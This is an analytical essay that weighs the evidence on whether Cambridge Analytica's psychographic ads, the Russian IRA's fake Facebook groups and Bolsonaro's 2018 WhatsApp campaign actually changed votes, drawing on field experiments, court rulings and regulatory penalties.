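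The database shows how the campaign classified people but not which ads they saw, which is hard to reconstruct without an archive. Black turnout fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016. The drop is as consistent with Barack Obama's absence from the ballot as with successful deterrence, since turnout was about 60% in 2004, before his first presidential campaign.

### Who paid

Cambridge Analytica closed in May 2018, so most of the penalties fell on Facebook. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* gives the two best known, a £500,000 fine from the ICO and $5 billion from the FTC. The British fine was the maximum the law then allowed. Facebook also paid $100 million to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors about the risk to users' data. Meta settled a class action by American users for $725 million and a case brought by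 Australia's privacy regulator for A$50 million. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers agreed to a $190 million settlement with shareholders, who had accused them of failing to protect the company from these costs.

Nix accepted a seven-year ban from running British companies. The government's Insolvency Service said his companies had offered clients unethical services, including honey traps and "voter disengagement campaigns". None of these authorities had to decide whether anyone voted differently as a result.

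### Whether personalised advertising persuades

The best-known evidence in favour of psychographics comes from an experiment with beauty ads. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski, Nave and colleagues (2017) showed ads written for extraverts or introverts to Facebook users who had liked pages associated with one trait or the other. Women who saw an ad that matched their presumed personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched ad. But the ads reached 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 people.

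In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) questioned even the relative difference. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's software then decides who within it sees each ad, and favours people who seem likely to respond. The women shown the matched ad may therefore have already differed from those shown the other one. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. The data could not settle the matter because the women had not been randomly assigned to the ads.

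Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, and their best estimate of the effect of calls, visits and mail on people's choice of candidate was zero. Early contact sometimes worked, but the effect had faded by election day. They found one notable exception, when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding voters who would object to them. That is a kind of targeting, but it depends on knowing voters' views rather than their personalities. Very few of the experiments involved online ads.

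Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) tested the advantage of targeting in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They measured how different kinds of people responded to a set of political messages, then used machine learning to pick the best message for each new participant. When all the messages were about the same policy, the targeted messages were on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, including showing everyone the single best message. The gain appeared mainly on one of two policies, and matching messages to more than one characteristic brought no detectable further gain. If that holds generally, a campaign that knows a voter's party gets most of the benefit, and the thousands of data points that Cambridge Analytica advertised add little.

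For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Levy and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, one with 36,906 Facebook users and one with 25,925 Instagram users. They removed political ads from some participants' feeds for six weeks of the presidential campaign and detected no change in turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. They also found that most presidential ads went to the candidate's own supporters rather than to undecided voters, often to raise money.

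*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen, Coppock and colleagues, 2023) evaluated an $8.9 million programme of anti-Trump ads aimed at two million voters in five contested states. Over eight months the ads had almost no effect on overall turnout. They seem to have raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Both estimates are uncertain, but they are the closest thing to a test of whether ads can deter people from voting, and they suggest an effect of a few voters in a thousand.

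Language models remove one practical limit on Nix's method, because they can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues (2025) found that the model beat human opponents in short online debates more often when it was given a few facts about the person it was arguing with. A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), put nearly 77,000 British adults into conversation with 19 models. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue up to 27%, largely because the models then made more factual claims, more of them false. Those models are now well behind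 the best, but the evidence so far gives more reason to worry about models that argue well with everyone than about models that tailor their arguments to each listener's personality.

### The arithmetic of 2016

Small effects can still matter in a close election. Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes, Wisconsin by 22,748 and Pennsylvania by 44,292, a combined margin of 77,744 out of nearly 14 million votes. Clinton would have become president if she had won all three states. Ads could have decided the result by switching 38,875 voters from Clinton to Trump, just over half the margin in each state, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. If they worked by keeping Clinton's supporters at home, they would have had to deter 77,747 people, the whole margin plus one in each state.

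What share of the audience this represents depends on how many voters the ads reached in the three states. Nobody knows that number, so the figures below are assumptions.

| Voters reached | Share who would have had to switch | Share who would have had to stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 5 million | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 0.8% |

If the ads reached a million people, they would have needed an effect far larger than the field experiments support to change the election result. If they reached ten million, the share of people they needed to sway is too small for most experiments to detect. Splitting the Facebook study's sample in half would give two groups of about 18,000 people each, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point in a simple comparison. A study of that size could therefore find no detectable effect even if the ads had moved enough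 votes to change who became president. The 2020 study also removed both parties' ads, whose effects may have cancelled each other out.

None of this is evidence that the ads changed the result. The same table applies to anything else that reached millions of voters in those states, such as the FBI director's letter about Clinton's emails or her decision not to campaign in Wisconsin after the primaries. When the margin is this small, dozens of things may each have been decisive, and the arithmetic doesn't show which ones were. It does weaken the case that ads decided the Brexit referendum. Leave won by 1,269,501 votes, so 634,751 people would have had to switch, or 6.3% of an audience of ten million.

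### Whether the effect matters

Some critics of the industry think that asking whether profiling works misses the point. Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica Explained* grants that no single data company could easily manipulate an entire election, since so many compete to influence the same voters, but it calls profiling dangerous because its purpose is to change how people behave. *Towards a holistic perspective on personal data and the data-driven election paradigm* argues that a fixation on "Does it work?" is shortsighted. It describes practices from around the world, such as a campaign app in India that asked for access to the phone's camera and microphone.

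This reply is right about part of the story. Kogan's app deceived its users, and their friends had no say. That would have been wrong even if every resulting ad had failed. It is also objectionable for a campaign to sort citizens by whether it wants them to stay at home, even before it shows them anything, and dark ads protect false statements from correction whether or not many people believe them. But the reply can't support the larger claim that manipulation decided the votes of 2016. *Data-driven elections*, Bennett and Lyon's (2019) introduction to research on voter surveillance, refers to a new realisation that elections are "to some extent" won by those who target voters best with personal data. Calling this a realisation assumes that it is true, but the experiments have mostly failed to find such an effect.

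European Union law mainly restricts the secrecy of political ads and their use of personal data. Since 10 October 2025, the EU's regulation on political advertising has required every political ad to carry a label showing who paid for it, which election it concerns and whether it was targeted. Online advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it directly from the people concerned, with their explicit and separate consent. They may not profile people by ethnicity, religion or political opinion. These rules would make it illegal to target political ads using the friends' likes that Kogan harvested or a "Deterrence" list based on race.

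Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025, citing complexity and legal uncertainty. Meta's ban also covers ads about social issues, so charities as well as parties lost a way to reach the public. Politicians can still post for free on Facebook and Instagram, where their reach depends on the ranking formula and on how many people share their posts.

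## Russian fake groups in 2016 and Bolsonaro's WhatsApp campaign in 2018

Rules on labelling political ads work only if buyers are honest about who they are. In the last chapter of *El enemigo conoce el sistema*, Peirano worries more about campaigners who pose as ordinary citizens. Her first case is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg company behind the fake American groups of 2016. In her account, the company used cheap Facebook ads to find people receptive to a theme, such as hostility to Islam. People posing as fellow Americans then drew them into groups with others who shared the same grievance. Over time, the groups became tribes, each defined by its enemies.

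The ads were a small part of this. Facebook said in 2017 that the IRA had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads, and most of its audience came from unpaid posts that users shared. Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, told Congress that up to 126 million Americans might have seen the IRA's posts over two years. He added that these posts made up about one in 23,000 items in American news feeds.

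### Two protests in Houston

Peirano's example is a pair of protests outside a Houston mosque. Heart of Texas, an IRA page that promoted Texan secession, advertised a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas" at noon on 21 May 2016. United Muslims of America, also created by the IRA, advertised one to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time, according to a Texas Tribune report quoted by Talking Points Memo. People came to both and traded insults in front of local news crews.

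Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the ads cost $200. The organisers from Heart of Texas never appeared, according to San Antonio Current. The committee's report, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency*, treats the episode as a sign of the IRA's "ideological flexibility". According to Wisconsin Muslim Journal, a researcher cited in the same report compared the intention to "arming two sides in a civil war".

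Peirano gives the wrong date for the protests and puts the crowd at about a hundred. Middle East Eye's *Russian 'trolls' on Facebook organised Islamophobic protest in Texas* reports about a dozen anti-Islam protesters, so her number can be right only if most of the crowd were counter-protesters. Some Houstonians disputed Burr's account of the counter-protest, and local Islamic groups took no part in it.

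Even so, a company in Russia got Americans to confront each other on a Texas street for the price of a dinner, but the episode is much weaker evidence that fake groups turn people into tribes. Heart of Texas eventually had hundreds of thousands of followers, and about a dozen people came to its protest, though many followers must have lived far from Houston or joined later. Those who brought Confederate flags and anti-Muslim slogans probably held their views before they saw the ad.

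### A doctrine that never existed

To explain the Russian operation, Peirano relies on the "Gerasimov doctrine", a supposed blueprint for a new kind of war by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff. Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, coined the label in a 2014 blog post about a speech by Gerasimov that a Russian military newspaper had printed in February 2013. He recalls in *Birth of a notion* that he chose the phrase to liven up the title and warned in the post that it was not a doctrine. Journalists and officials adopted it anyway. In March 2018, a year before Peirano's book came out, Galeotti (2018) withdrew the term in *Foreign Policy*, writing of the doctrine, "It doesn't exist." Riddle's *Russia’s armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine* also notes that Gerasimov is best known for a doctrine he didn't write.

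A doctrine would imply that generals had planned the fake groups as part of a war. Galeotti himself describes Russia as "a kleptocratic mess of feuding individuals and interests", in a passage reproduced in Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018). The IRA fits that description better. Its backer, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a businessman who had grown rich on state catering contracts and who boasted in 2022 of interfering in American elections. Peirano's mistake doesn't affect the evidence that the IRA ran the pages, which comes from Facebook's records and the indictment that special counsel Robert Mueller obtained in February 2018.

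### Whether the Russian posts changed opinions

Peirano concedes that we will never know whether Trump would have won without the operation. Researchers have since learned something about its effects on Twitter.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, used two surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who were frequent Twitter users. They had conducted the surveys in October and November 2017 for another study. Twitter later gave them the identities of the IRA's accounts, so they could compare people who came into contact with an IRA account between the two surveys with people who never had. Contact made no substantial difference to any of six measures, including feelings about the other party, political ideology and the number of political accounts people followed.

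Only 44 people had their first contact during that month, too few to reveal a small effect. When the researchers extended the period to more than two years, the number rose to 213 and they still found no effect. For that longer period, though, they had only one measure, where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative. The people most likely to interact with the trolls already followed mainly accounts on their own side. Among those who had any contact, interactions with the trolls made up about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

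Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 Americans several times in 2016 for *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, and collected eight months of pre-election posts from every account these people followed. About 15 people, 1% of the respondents, accounted for 70% of the potential exposure to Russian posts. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of four Russian posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

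People with more of these posts in their feeds did not change their views on eight policy issues, or their choice of candidate, in any way that favoured Trump. The best estimate was that exposure lowered the Trump vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 higher. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even if every extra Trump vote came from Clinton, the top of that range would have shifted the margin across the whole electorate by about a third of a point, less than half of Trump's lead in Wisconsin.

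This study is observational. The IRA chose its targets and users chose whom to follow, so people with many Russian posts in their feeds already differed from other people. The estimates also depend heavily on a few very exposed Republicans, and the same posts might have affected other voters differently. A working paper cited in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* did find that Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after IRA accounts contacted them. Its authors also call that result a correlation.

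The larger gap in the evidence concerns Facebook, where the IRA built the groups at the centre of Peirano's account. Most people in the 2016 study saw Russian posts because someone they followed had retweeted them. Belonging for months to a group with a false identity is a different experience, and nobody has measured how it affected the people who joined, so Peirano's claim about tribes remains largely untested.

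Studies of fake accounts also don't cover the hacked emails. Russian military intelligence stole them from the Democratic Party and from Clinton's campaign chairman, and WikiLeaks published them in the months before the vote. They reached the public mostly through newspapers and television. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russian interference probably helped elect Trump, in large part because the leaks changed what journalists reported and asked about. She relies mainly on earlier research on the effects of news coverage. Her argument is plausible, but it concerns editors' judgement more than the manipulation of people in groups.

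Eady and colleagues add that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, and so damaging their trust in elections. Anyone who retells the Houston story therefore has good reason to repeat Peirano's caveat.

### How a message travels on WhatsApp

Peirano's other case is the WhatsApp campaign for Jair Bolsonaro, the far-right congressman who won Brazil's presidency in October 2018. WhatsApp, which also belongs to Facebook's owner, encrypts each message on the sender's phone, and only the recipients' phones can decrypt it. The company cannot read what people send, so it cannot check a claim or attach a warning to it. WhatsApp also has no public page where journalists or opponents could find and answer false stories.

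In 2018 a WhatsApp group could have up to 256 members, and a user could forward a message to 20 chats at once. Someone who belonged to 20 full groups could send a picture to about 5,000 people, each of whom could forward it again. The picture arrived from a cousin or a colleague, with nothing to show who had made it. In January 2019 WhatsApp lowered the limit to five chats, which cut the reach of a single forward to about 1,300 people. According to *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), such limits delay the spread of a message considerably but fail to stop the most viral material in public groups.

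WhatsApp was hard to avoid because many Brazilians on low incomes had phone plans that let them use it without drawing on their data allowance, a practice known as zero-rating. When the allowance ran out, they could still receive a forwarded image or voice message, but they could not open a newspaper's website to check it. A commercial deal between phone companies and a platform therefore helped determine which claims people could verify. This directly connects Peirano's chapter on infrastructure to her chapter on manipulation. In 2022 WhatsApp was still Brazil's most popular app and the second most popular for news, according to *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024).

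WhatsApp shows messages in the order they arrive rather than ranking them by predicted engagement, and people decide what to pass on. The Brazilian case therefore supports Peirano's claim about covert campaigns but not her claim about recommendation algorithms. If anything, it is evidence against overstating the importance of these algorithms, because frightening and false material spread widely without them. Algorithms may still have had an indirect role, since people also shared links to YouTube and Facebook in their groups.

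### Volunteers and professionals

Evangelista and Bruno (2019), in *WhatsApp and political instability in Brazil*, begin with the puzzle of how Bolsonaro won with little of what usually wins Brazilian elections. In the first round, his party had only a few seconds of television advertising per broadcast. One hypothesis is that his campaign made up for this by using internet platforms to speak to voters directly.

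Researchers who joined open groups found both organisation and enthusiasm. Piaia and Alves (2020) analysed 194,710 messages from 21 pro-Bolsonaro groups between September and November 2018. A small number of participants dominated the conversation, but the groups were loosely organised and overlapped with everyday networks of family, work and church. The newspaper *O Globo* had reported that Bolsonaro's digital team was supplying about 1,500 groups. A Rio research institute followed 110 open political groups for ITS Rio's *Poder Computacional* (2018), looking for coordination between them and signs of automated posting. Other research on the campaign found that right-wing groups were more active than left-wing ones. Many of the people forwarding the material were real supporters, unlike the Texans the IRA had invented.

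Much of what they forwarded was misleading. Cristina Tardáguila, Fabrício Benevenuto and Pablo Ortellado (2018), in *Fake News Is Poisoning Brazilian Politics*, examined the 50 most widely shared images out of 100,000 that had circulated in 347 public groups. Eight were completely false, 16 were real pictures taken out of context or paired with distorted data, and four made claims without a reliable source. Together, these made up 56% of the sample. Only four images were fully truthful. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp*, later released a collection of fake images from the same election for other researchers.

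The 56% figure applies to the most popular images in groups that anyone could join. Private family groups may have been better or worse, and encryption makes it very difficult to find out.

### The bulk messages and the court

On 18 October 2018, ten days before the runoff, the journalist Patrícia Campos Mello reported in *Folha de S.Paulo* that businesses were paying agencies to send huge numbers of WhatsApp messages attacking Bolsonaro's opponent, Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party. Some contracts were worth up to 12 million reais, then about $3.2 million. The agencies either used the candidate's lists of supporters or sold lists of phone numbers.

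If the report was right, the businesses had broken the law in two ways, because Brazil had banned company donations to campaigns in 2015 and did not allow campaigns to use purchased contact lists. *Folha* named the Havan department stores, whose owner, Luciano Hang, denied taking part. Bolsonaro said he could not control what sympathetic businesspeople did. In December the paper reported that a network of agencies had fraudulently used the names and tax numbers of elderly people to register SIM cards, which the agencies needed because WhatsApp blocks numbers that send too many messages.

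WhatsApp confirmed part of the story in October 2019. Ben Supple, who managed its policy on elections, told a journalism festival in Colombia that companies had sent bulk messages during the Brazilian campaign, in breach of WhatsApp's terms. His statement did not establish who had paid for the messages.

The Workers' Party and its allies asked the Superior Electoral Court to remove Bolsonaro and his vice-president from office. On 28 October 2021 the judges unanimously refused. Most accepted that someone had used bulk messaging to help Bolsonaro, but they did not find the abuse serious enough to annul an election. The judge in charge of the case, Luis Felipe Salomão, explained that the court would have needed to know what the messages said, how many people they reached, how voters responded, how far the candidates were involved and whether companies had paid, most of which the evidence did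 not establish.

Encryption hid the messages from opponents during the campaign and from the judges three years later. The court still established that, in future cases, a candidate who benefits from mass disinformation on messaging apps can lose office. Alexandre de Moraes, one of the judges, warned that anyone who tried it in 2022 would go to prison. The court had also started working with WhatsApp before the 2020 local elections, and together they built a chatbot that gave voters election information and let them send claims to fact-checkers.

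### Whether WhatsApp changed votes

Bolsonaro won the runoff by 10.8 million votes. WhatsApp messages could have decided it only if they made nearly 5.4 million people switch to him. Voters had plenty of other reasons to reject the Workers' Party in 2018, after a deep recession and a vast corruption scandal. Its most popular politician, the former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was in prison and could not run. A man also stabbed Bolsonaro at a rally in September, which brought him weeks of news coverage. No experiment from that year separates the effect of the messages from everything else.

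*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar, Nagler and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from Brazil's next presidential election. The researchers recruited WhatsApp users before the first round in October 2022. They asked a randomly chosen group to switch off automatic downloads and avoid opening images, videos and voice messages on the app for three weeks, though participants could still read text. Afterwards, this group remembered seeing fewer of the false rumours that had circulated in the campaign, so WhatsApp media had been exposing people to falsehoods. But they were no better than the comparison group at telling true stories from false ones, and their political polarisation did not measurably change.

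The study lasted only three weeks, and participants could hear the same rumours from friends who had kept their downloads on. Still, it is the best available test of Peirano's claim in the setting where the claim seems strongest. It also separates exposure to false stories from their effect on beliefs, which her definition of disinformation does not. The false stories reached people, but removing many of them left beliefs largely unchanged.

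More recent Brazilian research has shifted from how the far right wins votes to how it keeps its supporters together. Evangelista and Mesquita (2026), in *Trabalho na mídia, capitalismo de vigilância e a ascensão da ideologia*, used ethnography to study far-right WhatsApp and Telegram groups and YouTube channels. Ferrari (2024), in a dissertation at the University of Brasília, examined 613 messages attacking the integrity of elections, taken from 331 WhatsApp groups and 180 Telegram groups that openly supported Bolsonaro. Ferrari selected the messages because they made such attacks, so their number does not measure how common the attacks were.

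Bolsonaro lost to Lula in 2022 by less than two percentage points, and in January 2023 thousands of his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, convinced that the vote had been stolen. They had heard the accusation in their groups, and Bolsonaro had made it publicly for years as president.
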